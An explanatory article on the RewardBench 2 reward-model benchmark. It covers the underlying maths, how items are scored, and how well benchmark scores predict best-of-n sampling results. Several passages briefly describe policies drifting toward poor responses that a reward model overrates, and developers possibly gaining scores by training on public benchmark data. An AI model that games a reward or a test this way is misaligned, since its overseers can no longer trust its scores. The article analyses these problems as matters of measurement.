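# RewardBench 2 scores and how well they predict best-of-n sampling and PPO training

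## Reward models, their two uses, and what a benchmark correlation measures

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these numbers during post-training, the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. RewardBench 2 is a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the right answer the highest score on a fixed set of prompts and answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced it at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit laboratory, in *RewardBench 2* (2025).

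RewardBench 2 also compares its benchmark scores with how well reward models perform in two uses. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model picks the best of several finished responses. In PPO training, it supplies the signal used to retrain the language model. The scores tracked results closely in best-of-n sampling but much less closely in PPO training. Understanding this difference requires some background on how reward models work and what a correlation can show.

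### From preference pairs to a score

Nobody has a formula for the quality of an answer, but comparisons are fairly easy to collect. A person or a language model compares two responses to the same prompt and labels the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training a language model on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as to recent machine learning.

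The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends on their scores as follows:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

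Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change any response's chance of winning. A raw score of 4.2 therefore means little by itself, and Malik and colleagues point out that raw scores from different reward models are not comparable.

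To build a reward model, engineers copy an existing language model and replace its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe this set-up and the loss that goes with it. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the following quantity small, averaged over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs:

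$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}},\,y_{\text{rejected}}) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_\theta(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r_\theta(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right) \right]$$

The expression in brackets is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins. If the reward model scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the rejected response two points higher, the pair adds about 2.13, so most of the change to the weights comes from pairs the model still ranks incorrectly.

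### Two uses for the score

The language model that writes the responses is called the policy. The simpler way to improve its output is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \ldots, y_n\}} r(x, y)$$

If four responses score 1.2, −0.4, 2.9 and 0.3, best-of-$n$ sampling returns the third and discards the rest. The policy's weights don't change, but the system has to generate $n$ responses for every prompt instead of one.

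The other use changes the weights, so that the policy writes better responses at the first attempt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, does this in a loop:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty for how far the policy has moved from its starting point.
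3. An update to the weights makes responses that did better than expected more likely, and responses that did worse less likely.
4. The loop starts again with the updated policy.

"Proximal" refers to a safeguard in step 3. PPO clips each update, so that there is nothing to gain from changing the probability of a piece of text by more than a set ratio in one go. Over the whole run, the objective is:

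$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy writes response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the starting policy. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its weight. With $\beta = 0.05$, a response that has become a thousand times more likely than it was at the start loses about 0.35 points of reward. The penalty is needed because a reward model was trained on a limited range of text, and its scores can be badly wrong outside that range. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards poor responses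 that the reward model scores highly.

Two other training methods come up repeatedly in this literature. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to imitate example responses and usually comes first. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs, like a reward model, but applies them directly to the policy. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives

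$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry probability uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy's own probabilities and no separate reward model.

### The Llama and Tulu family

A reward model begins life as a copy of some language model, and the choice of which one turns out to matter a great deal for PPO. Most of the models in the RewardBench 2 training experiments descend from Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. Meta did its own post-training on it and released the result as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Ai2 took the same base model and post-trained it separately, in stages, under the name Tulu 3:

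```
Llama 3.1 8B (base)
├── Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
└── Tulu 3 8B SFT
    └── Tulu 3 8B DPO
        └── Tulu 3 8B RL
```

The Tulu branch runs from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to a final round of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT as the policy in both of their experiments. A reward model that starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct therefore has the same pretrained base as that policy but different post-training.

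The paper uses "lineage" loosely for these relationships between models. In one passage, all of these models belong to the lineage of the Llama base model, while in others the Instruct and Tulu branches count as different lineages. Below, "lineage" refers to the post-training branch, because that is the sense that matters for the PPO results.

### Why a cheap test is attractive

The direct way to find out whether a reward model is good for training is to train a policy with it and test the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. LMArena's blog post about the same work, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, says such training can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

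Malik and colleagues report that one of their PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU hours. Running the benchmark on about 160 models took around 30 GPU hours in total, roughly 4% of that. They trained about 120 reward models with eight billion parameters. One PPO run for each would have taken about 92,000 GPU hours, more than the 55,000 that the entire project used.

Best-of-n sampling takes less work to test than PPO training because every reward model can score the same stored responses, though those responses still have to be generated and graded. A benchmark that predicted performance in both uses would let developers screen many reward models and run the more demanding tests on only a few.

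### What a correlation measures

To check whether a benchmark predicts anything, researchers treat each reward model as a point. Its benchmark score is $x_i$, and the result it produces in practice, such as the average test score of the policy trained with it, is $y_i$. The usual summary of these points is the Pearson correlation coefficient. By convention it is also written $r$, though it has nothing to do with the reward:

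$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. The coefficient is 1 when all points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no linear trend. Its square is the share of the variation in results that a straight line accounts for, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to 81%.

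The coefficient depends heavily on which points go into it. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Reward models | Benchmark scores | Results after training | Pearson $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: five similar models | 58, 60, 62, 64, 66 | 60, 61, 58, 61, 60 | 0.00 |
| Group A plus one very weak model | the same, and 12 | the same, and 40 | 0.98 |
| Group B: six models, widely spread | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 43, 47, 47, 52, 50, 53 | 0.92 |
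| Group B, top three only | 50, 60, 70 | 52, 50, 53 | 0.33 |
| Group B plus one high scorer that trains badly | the same, and 80 | the same, and 42 | 0.22 |

In group A, the correlation across the five models is zero, so the benchmark is useless for choosing among them. Adding one terrible sixth model makes the correlation almost perfect without making the benchmark any more useful for choosing among the original five. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, show the same effect in simulated data, and also show that pooling two separate clusters of points can create a correlation that neither cluster has by itself.

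Spearman's correlation, which replaces the values with their ranks, is a partial remedy. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* shows that it does not depend on how far away a single outlier lies. For group A with the weak model included, it is 0.44, well below 0.98.

In group B, by contrast, the benchmark follows the results across the full range, but the top three models alone would show a weak correlation because the differences between them are about as small as the noise. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it also occurs outside machine learning. In *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, the reference oxygen readings of healthy young adults after activity all fell between 96% and 99%, and changing one of the device's twenty readings by a few points was enough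 to shift the correlation coefficient appreciably. The weak correlation in the last row of the table has a different cause. A single model that scores well on the benchmark but gives poor results in training lowers the correlation from 0.92 to 0.22.

The reliability of a correlation also depends on sample size. When Makin and Orban de Xivry drew 15 points from two unrelated variables, the correlations that passed the usual significance test by chance were between about 0.5 and 0.75 in size. With 100 points, they were between about 0.2 and 0.25. The best-of-n experiment for RewardBench 2 has 113 reward models and the PPO experiment has only 17, so the same coefficient is much more reliable in the best-of-n experiment.

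### The first RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues used the first RewardBench, released in 2024, to rank more than 80 models. Each item was a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model got the item right if it scored the chosen response higher, so random guessing would score 50%. The items covered chat, safety and reasoning, and many came from existing tests of language models such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The top entry in the paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0.

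Later that year, Frick and colleagues tested whether a high score led to a better language model. They picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored all of them with every reward model. For each reward model and prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response from a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one. They then used DPO on these pairs to produce nine language models whose training differed only in the reward model used. They put these models and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and collected 12,190 votes in total.

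Among these top reward models, RewardBench score correlated negatively with human preference for the trained model. ArmoRM ranked fifth of the nine. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although the margins were well within the error bars. Larger reward models did not reliably do better either. The 340-billion-parameter reward model came last, and a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version by 31 Arena points.

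The correlation's negative sign should not be given much weight. It rests on only nine data points, all from the upper end of the leaderboard, so range restriction applies. The Arena scores span 44 points, with an uncertainty of roughly ten points in each direction. Frick and colleagues caution that the result holds for one starting model and for DPO, and that a reward model may need different qualities for PPO. The result is decent evidence that RewardBench had stopped separating good reward models from very good ones, but weak evidence that a lower score was better. Several of the people who built RewardBench, including Lambert and Pyatkin, later built its successor.

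## How the benchmark scores a reward model: new prompts and one right answer among four

RewardBench 2 keeps the basic set-up of the first RewardBench. The main changes Malik and colleagues made were to where the prompts come from and how many wrong responses the right one has to outscore.

### Prompts that other tests had not used

About 70% of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts are questions real people typed to a chatbot. They come from the project behind WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations, but WildChat's public releases did not include them. Another 450 prompts, all about safety, come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a language model should decline. Malik and colleagues wrote the last 102 themselves, with some help from AI models. They used automatic classifiers and their own reading to narrow the pool to about 3,000 prompts, then cut it further by hand. They also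 compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap.

The overlap check matters because shared prompts can make a benchmark seem to predict downstream results better than it would on new prompts. Suppose a reward model benchmark takes its prompts from MATH, a set of competition problems, and researchers also measure best-of-n sampling on MATH. Any quirk of those problems will raise or lower both scores together, which inflates the correlation between them. Training on MATH solutions can have the same effect, because the reward model would do well on both measures without being any better on new problems.

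One problem with earlier benchmarks is that they draw on tests also used to measure downstream performance. Preference Proxy Evaluations, released by Frick and colleagues, builds its correctness section from five existing tests, including MATH and the instruction-following test IFEval. The first RewardBench took prompts from AlpacaEval. Malik and colleagues include all three among the seven tests they use to measure best-of-n sampling.

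The check looks only for shared text, so it can't detect shared skills, and one part of RewardBench 2 takes its instructions from a newer benchmark in the style of IFEval. The prompts also stopped being new in June 2025, when Ai2 published them with the right answers marked. Wang (2025) notes in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that the easiest way to game such a public benchmark is to train on its data. Filters that look for shared word sequences can miss a paraphrased copy.

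### One item, from prompt to score

In one of the math items, a user gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. To build items like this, Malik and colleagues had several strong math models answer each prompt five times, and took the most common answer as correct. A language model then checked which responses matched that answer. They combined one matching response with three that didn't match, and checked every math item by hand. In the triangle item, the right response calls the triangle acute and scalene. The three wrong ones call it obtuse, and one of them claims that 80° is greater than 90°.

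The reward model scores the four responses one at a time. Suppose it gives the right response 3.1 and the wrong ones 2.7, 1.4 and −0.2. The right response has the highest score, so the item counts as correct. If the first wrong response had scored 3.3 instead, the item would count as a failure, even though the right response still beats the other two. Writing $y_c$ for the right response and $y_1, y_2, y_3$ for the wrong ones, the rule is:

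$$\text{item correct} \iff r(x, y_c) > \max\{\,r(x, y_1),\; r(x, y_2),\; r(x, y_3)\,\}$$

A reward model that scored at random would rank the right response first a quarter of the time, compared with half the time on the first RewardBench. This lower baseline leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score, which helps most on hard questions, where even good reward models score only slightly above chance.

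Beating three wrong responses at once is also harder than beating each of them separately. On 100 prompts, a reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy against each wrong response makes 10 mistakes against each of the three. It gets 90 prompts right if all these mistakes fall on the same 10 prompts, but only 70 if they fall on 30 different ones. In general, a reward model with pairwise accuracy $p$ can score anywhere between $3p - 2$ and $p$.

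If a reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 90% and its mistakes are independent, it would score the right response above all three wrong ones $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of the time. But real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The same right response is in all three comparisons, so when it gets an unusually low score, it tends to score below more than one wrong response. This is also why random scoring gives 25% and not $0.5^3$, which is 12.5%. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow bell curves of equal width, a pairwise accuracy of 90% corresponds to about 78% on the four-way test.

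### The six domains

Malik and colleagues divide the prompts into six domains, each with its own way of producing wrong responses:

| Domain | Prompts | What the right response does | Where the wrong responses come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | Ordinary mistakes, plus errors that a model inserted on instruction |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Obeys an added rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | Responses that break the rule |
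| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct answer | Ordinary mistakes |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that it should decline | Responses that comply |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question the user asked | Answers to slightly altered versions of the question |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | Incorrect answers to the same question |

The benchmark score is the plain average of the six domain scores, regardless of how many prompts each domain has. One Ties prompt therefore counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt.

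The right answers are more certain in some domains than in others. In Precise Instruction Following, a short program checks whether a response obeys the rule. In Factuality, GPT-4o labelled the responses as accurate or inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of each four, and Malik and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This removes many doubtful items, and perhaps some of the hardest questions, but it can't remove errors that both models share. Reward models missed natural mistakes more often than deliberately inserted ones, but the domain includes both kinds because there were too few natural mistakes to fill it.

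Safety has a more obvious gap, because the right response is always the one that declines. In one item, for example, a user wants instructions for a homemade tattoo gun. A reward model that scored every refusal highly would do very well here, even if it also gave high scores to refusals of harmless requests. The first RewardBench would have exposed this fault because it included prompts that a model should answer.

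Malik and colleagues took the responses from 20 models, along with some written by people. They had found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they started from, so a narrower mix could have given some reward models an unfair advantage. In Precise Instruction Following, however, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, a well-written response that broke the rule might be compared with a poor one that followed it, and it wouldn't be clear which deserved the higher score.

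### The rule for Ties

Ties covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Picking one winner makes no sense here, so the domain has a two-part rule. The first part requires every correct answer to score higher than every incorrect one. The second compares two gaps, and requires the gap between the correct and incorrect answers to be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. If $C$ is the set of correct answers and $W$ the set of incorrect ones, the two conditions are:

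$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) > \max_{y \in W} r(x,y)$$

$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \max_{y \in W} r(x,y) \;>\; \max_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \min_{y \in C} r(x,y)$$

Here is how three invented reward models would do on the rainbow question, with brown as the only incorrect answer:

| Red | Green | Blue | Brown | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 2.1 | Met | Met (2.3 against 0.6) |
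| 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | Met | Not met (0.9 against 3.0) |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Not met | Not met |

The second reward model identifies the right answers, but it scores red much higher than blue for no good reason. The domain score is a weighted combination of the two parts, but the paper doesn't give the weights. Some Ties prompts have 20 or more answers, according to the project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

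### How hard it is, and who leads

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench, partly because it is harder to pick the right answer from four than from two. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which led the first RewardBench paper with 89.0, scores 66.5 on the new benchmark. Under the bell-curve assumption above, a model that is right on 89% of pairs would get about 76% on a four-way test. The format would therefore explain a little over half of its drop, and harder questions would explain the rest. This estimate is rough because the two benchmarks cover different domains.

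The table shows some of the results Malik and colleagues published with the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, meaning it reads the responses and either picks the best or rates each one. The other three are reward models that output a number.

| Model | Average | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
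| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 77.2 | 55.3 | 81.1 | 65.7 | 83.4 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| Ai2's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reward model | 72.8 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 90.7 | 89.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5 | 41.9 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 76.6 | 82.2 |

Precise Instruction Following was the hardest domain by a wide margin. Many good reward models scored around 40% there, 15 points better than guessing. Small differences in the average score don't mean much, because with this number of prompts the sampling error on a score near 75 is a little over one point. The top five models were within 1.1 points of each other.

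In the current version of the paper, the new leader is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 84.1 with only eight billion parameters. Its developers have not released the preference data they trained it on, and Wang questions whether the Skywork V2 results are as good as they look. He tested several Skywork models on part of another benchmark, JudgeBench, after removing an irrelevant formatting instruction from the prompts. A sister model trained on more data fell by 13.6 points, which suggests that it had adapted to the benchmark's wording. The model that leads RewardBench 2 fell by only 4.6 points, about the same as older Skywork models. RewardBench 2 had also been public for only about a month when the Skywork report appeared, so its data had less time to leak into training. Wang's other complaint, that the report never tests whether these reward models are useful for training a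 policy, is harder to answer.

More recent papers report high scores for judge models, but they often change the scoring. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash reusable written judging instructions for each domain, and its score rose from 68.3 to 86.8. The higher score excludes Ties, so it can't be treated as a new record on the full benchmark. The researchers also used 100 items per domain to develop the instructions, which left only about 60 Precise Instruction Following items for the test.

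*Auto-Rubric* (2025) includes all six domains and reports that the judge model Qwen3-32B's score rose from 75.6 to 82.3. These figures match an average over prompts, which gives larger domains more weight. The benchmark weights the six domains equally, which gives scores of 70.9 and 79.4.

Papers also differ in how they score ties, which are common because judge models often give several responses the same rating out of ten. Malik and colleagues award half a point if the right response ties for first with one other, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) counts any tie for first as a failure. A judge that gave every response a seven would score 25% under the first rule and zero under the second. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses comparisons instead of ratings. Its judge compares the right response with each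 wrong one, in both orders, and the right response has to beat all of them.

### What the format shares with best-of-n sampling and PPO

In the five domains other than Ties, the test is very close to best-of-n sampling with $n = 4$. Only the top-scoring response counts in both, so one bad response with an inflated score can spoil the result, however well the reward model ranks the others. The four-way test therefore penalises a weakness that pairwise accuracy can hide. However, in best-of-n sampling all the responses come from one policy, and several or none may be right, whereas these domains always have exactly one right response per prompt and usually mix responses from different models.

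PPO is less like the test, because it uses the size of each score as well as the order. Suppose a second reward model gives the four triangle responses 31, 27, 14 and −2, ten times the scores in the earlier example. It gets the same benchmark result and picks the same response in best-of-n sampling. In PPO, unless the developers rescaled the rewards first, they would be ten times as large relative to the KL penalty, so the penalty would do much less to keep the policy near its starting point. Ties scoring does use the gaps between scores, but it compares them only with each other, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the result there either.

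The gap between two responses' scores also indicates how confident the reward model is, since the Bradley-Terry model converts the gap into a probability that the higher-scoring response wins. A reward model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the higher-scoring response actually wins. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with a reward model's benchmark accuracy, so two reward models with the same accuracy can differ in calibration.

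The benchmark's responses also never change, whereas a policy in PPO training keeps generating new ones. A reward model can do well on the benchmark's responses from 20 other models and still give inaccurate scores to text that the policy only starts to generate halfway through training.

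## Best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models: a correlation of 0.87

To test whether benchmark scores carry over to best-of-n sampling, Malik and colleagues had one language model write responses and 113 reward models choose among them. The model that wrote the responses, called the generator, was Tulu 3 8B SFT. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests, or to a sample of the prompts where a test was very large:

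| Test | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Answers to grade-school math word problems |
| MATH | Answers to competition math problems |
| IFEval | Text that obeys rules a program can check, such as a minimum length |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Replies to open-ended requests, which a language model compares with another model's replies |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Answers to difficult reasoning puzzles |
| PopQA | Short facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure |
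| HumanEval+ | Short Python functions that have to pass a set of checks |

Each reward model scored all 16 responses to a prompt, and the researchers graded the highest-scoring response as if it were the generator's only answer. They then averaged the seven test results for each reward model. All the reward models scored the same responses, so any difference between their averages comes from which responses they scored highest.

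Using a single generator also removes most of the bias that reward models have towards text from their own starting model. If a reward model adds the same bonus to all 16 responses, its top choice stays the same.

### What 0.87 means

Across the 113 reward models, the Pearson correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87. A linear fit therefore accounts for about 76% of the variance in the results (0.87² ≈ 0.76). Shared questions are unlikely to explain the correlation, given the overlap check on the benchmark's prompts.

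Variance uses squared differences, which makes the fit sound tighter than it is. In test points, the typical error of a prediction from the line is $\sqrt{1 - 0.87^2}$, or 49%, of the error from predicting the average result for every reward model. So two reward models with the same benchmark score can still give noticeably different results.

The usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.87 is 0.82 to 0.91, if the 113 reward models are treated as independent. They aren't fully independent, because the pool combines published reward models with ones the researchers trained, many of which share a base model and training data and differ only in settings such as the learning rate. If the pool carried only as much information as 30 unrelated reward models, the interval would be 0.74 to 0.94. The correlation would still be strong, but its second decimal place would not be very meaningful.

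### Which domains track which tests

Of the six domains, Factuality had the highest correlation with the test results. Malik and colleagues find this encouraging, since spotting false statements is useful in many kinds of task. Math scores predicted results especially well on GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval+.

LMArena reports that in the earlier work on Preference Proxy Evaluations, math was the best single domain for predicting how people would vote on language models after DPO training. That comparison had only nine reward models and used a different measure of success, so the two findings don't contradict each other. They suggest that the most informative domain depends on what the reward model is for.

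Focus and Ties correlated less with the results. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the seven tests, none of which directly measures the skills these two domains cover. The format of the domains makes this plausible. The wrong responses in Focus answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked, and a generator solving a GSM8K problem probably makes this mistake less often than a reasoning error. Ties penalises a reward model for scoring one correct answer far above another, but this does no harm in best-of-n sampling on a question with a fixed set of right answers, because either choice gets full marks.

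Safety has a similar problem, because none of the seven tests is about refusing harmful requests. The 0.87 correlation is therefore weak evidence of whether a reward model would pick a safe response over a harmful one. Focus, Ties and Safety together make up half of the benchmark score.

The choice of training data can raise one domain and lower another. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference mixes, which are datasets of chosen and rejected responses. The Tulu mix has about 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged, and the Skywork mix has about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. These are the best reward models they trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT on each mix alone:

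| Preference mix | Factuality | Math | Focus | Safety | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 74.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 | 81.1 | 63.5 |
| Skywork | 62.9 | 60.7 | 93.7 | 88.0 | 66.7 |

The Skywork model scores higher on the benchmark because of Focus and Safety, but it is much weaker on Factuality, the domain that best predicts the test results. Of the reward models that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained only on the Skywork mix, two have best-of-16 results. Both did worse than five Tulu-mix models whose benchmark scores were at least five points lower.

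Weaker Factuality may be the reason, but the training data may also explain the result. The Tulu mix includes responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the generator used in this experiment. Unlike the Skywork-only models, reward models trained on that mix had therefore already been trained to compare this generator's responses. Either way, someone who wants a reward model for factual questions should look at the Factuality score as well as the average.

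### Why IFEval and PopQA are harder to predict

Results on IFEval and PopQA correlated less with RewardBench 2 scores than results on the other five tests did. IFEval and PopQA also correlate less with those five tests, which Malik and colleagues take as a sign that the two depend less on the skills the others share.

If that is right, a benchmark that predicts the other tests well can't also predict IFEval very well. Let $a$ be the correlation between the benchmark and the average of the other tests, and $b$ the correlation between that average and IFEval. The correlation between the benchmark and IFEval then has a ceiling:

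$$r_{\max} = ab + \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}$$

With invented values of $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, the ceiling is 0.69. A benchmark would reach that ceiling only if it also measured the skill that distinguishes IFEval from the other tests. If it measured only what the other tests share, the correlation would be about $ab$, or 0.27.

But a lot of noise in the IFEval results would produce the same pattern. They would correlate weakly with the benchmark and every other test, even if all of them depended on the same skill. Suppose the true correlation is 0.9, but only half the variance in the IFEval results would reappear with a new set of responses. The observed correlation would then be $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.64.

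PopQA seems especially prone to this. A small language model often gets all 16 responses wrong when a question is about an obscure fact, so every reward model fails on that prompt. On well-known facts, all 16 may be right. The differences between reward models would then depend on the prompts with both right and wrong responses, and if there are few of those, luck has a larger effect.

For IFEval, a separate skill is a more plausible explanation, because even good reward models are poor at checking whether a response obeys a precise rule. Noise may still contribute. Scores on Precise Instruction Following ranged only from 31.9 to 45.0 across the best reward models Malik and colleagues trained for each combination of base model and data. With 160 prompts, each score has a sampling error of about four points, so this domain can't distinguish very sharply between the models.

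Generating another 16 responses per prompt and ranking the reward models again could distinguish the two explanations. If the ranking on IFEval stayed much the same, that would suggest a separate skill, while a large change would suggest noise. Another check is whether the matching domain predicts the test better than the overall score does. Malik and colleagues say that related domains and tests correlate particularly well, but the example they discuss is Math, not instruction following.

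### Why the generator had to be weak

Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger generators: the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They decided against all three because more of the 16 responses were already correct, so the reward model's choice among them made less difference.

Here is how the number of correct responses limits what an experiment like this can measure on a single prompt:

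| Correct responses out of 16 | Success rate of a random pick | Success rate of a perfect reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 12.5% | 100% | 87.5 points |
| 8 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 15 | 94% | 100% | 6 points |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

When 15 of the 16 responses are correct, even a reward model that picks at random will nearly always succeed. The gap between good and bad reward models shrinks, but the random noise in the results remains. Malik and colleagues saw this with the stronger generators, where results on different tests no longer correlated.

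*RMB* (2024), another reward model benchmark, addresses the same problem by varying the generators with the difficulty of each test. A poor match between generator and difficulty could make the responses impossible to tell apart.

Choosing a weak generator is a reasonable way to test whether the benchmark measures anything useful, but it makes the 0.87 a favourable case. Tulu 3 8B SFT looked suitable partly because the seven tests correlated highly with one another. Those high correlations also make the average over the tests more reliable, which raises the correlation that any decent benchmark can reach. The correlation would probably be lower for a developer whose model already answers most prompts correctly.

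Malik and colleagues also interpret low correlations between tests in two different ways. They treat them as a sign that the experiment has lost its signal when the generators are stronger, but as a sign of separate skills for IFEval and PopQA with the weak generator. Both readings may be correct, but a low correlation alone isn't enough to determine which one applies.

A stronger generator would also produce a useful mix of right and wrong responses if the prompts were hard enough for it. The correlation of 0.87 might then hold, but this experiment can't confirm that. A stronger model's mistakes may be more convincing than those of Tulu 3 8B SFT, and a reward model that rejects obvious errors may miss subtle ones. The benchmark does include some wrong responses from stronger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its scores have some bearing on how well reward models catch such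 mistakes.

### What happens with other values of n

The experiment used only $n = 16$. To see how this could affect the correlation, suppose response quality and reward scores both follow bell curves, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them for a given reward model. On average, the response it picks is better than a typical one by:

$$\text{gain} = \rho \times m_n$$

Quality is measured in standard deviations, and $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16. A reward model with $\rho = 0.6$ gains 0.62 with four responses and 1.06 with 16, while one with $\rho = 0.4$ gains 0.41 and 0.71, respectively. The better reward model's lead therefore grows from 0.21 with four responses to 0.35 with 16.

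Under these assumptions, the reward models keep the same order at any $n$, but the order is harder to detect when $n$ is small. With only four responses per prompt, the differences between reward models should be smaller and the correlation with the benchmark somewhat weaker.

The assumptions themselves become doubtful with hundreds of responses. If a reward model is usually accurate but gives an absurdly high score to one bad response in 500, it will pick such a response for about 3% of prompts when there are 16 responses per prompt, and for about 63% when there are 500. The benchmark's four responses per prompt would rarely expose this fault, so the order of reward models at very large $n$ could differ from their order at 16.

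### Choosing among the best reward models

Malik and colleagues deliberately included reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores. They trained some on preference pairs with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, which taught those models to score the worse response higher. The lowest benchmark score was 6.1, far below what guessing would achieve.

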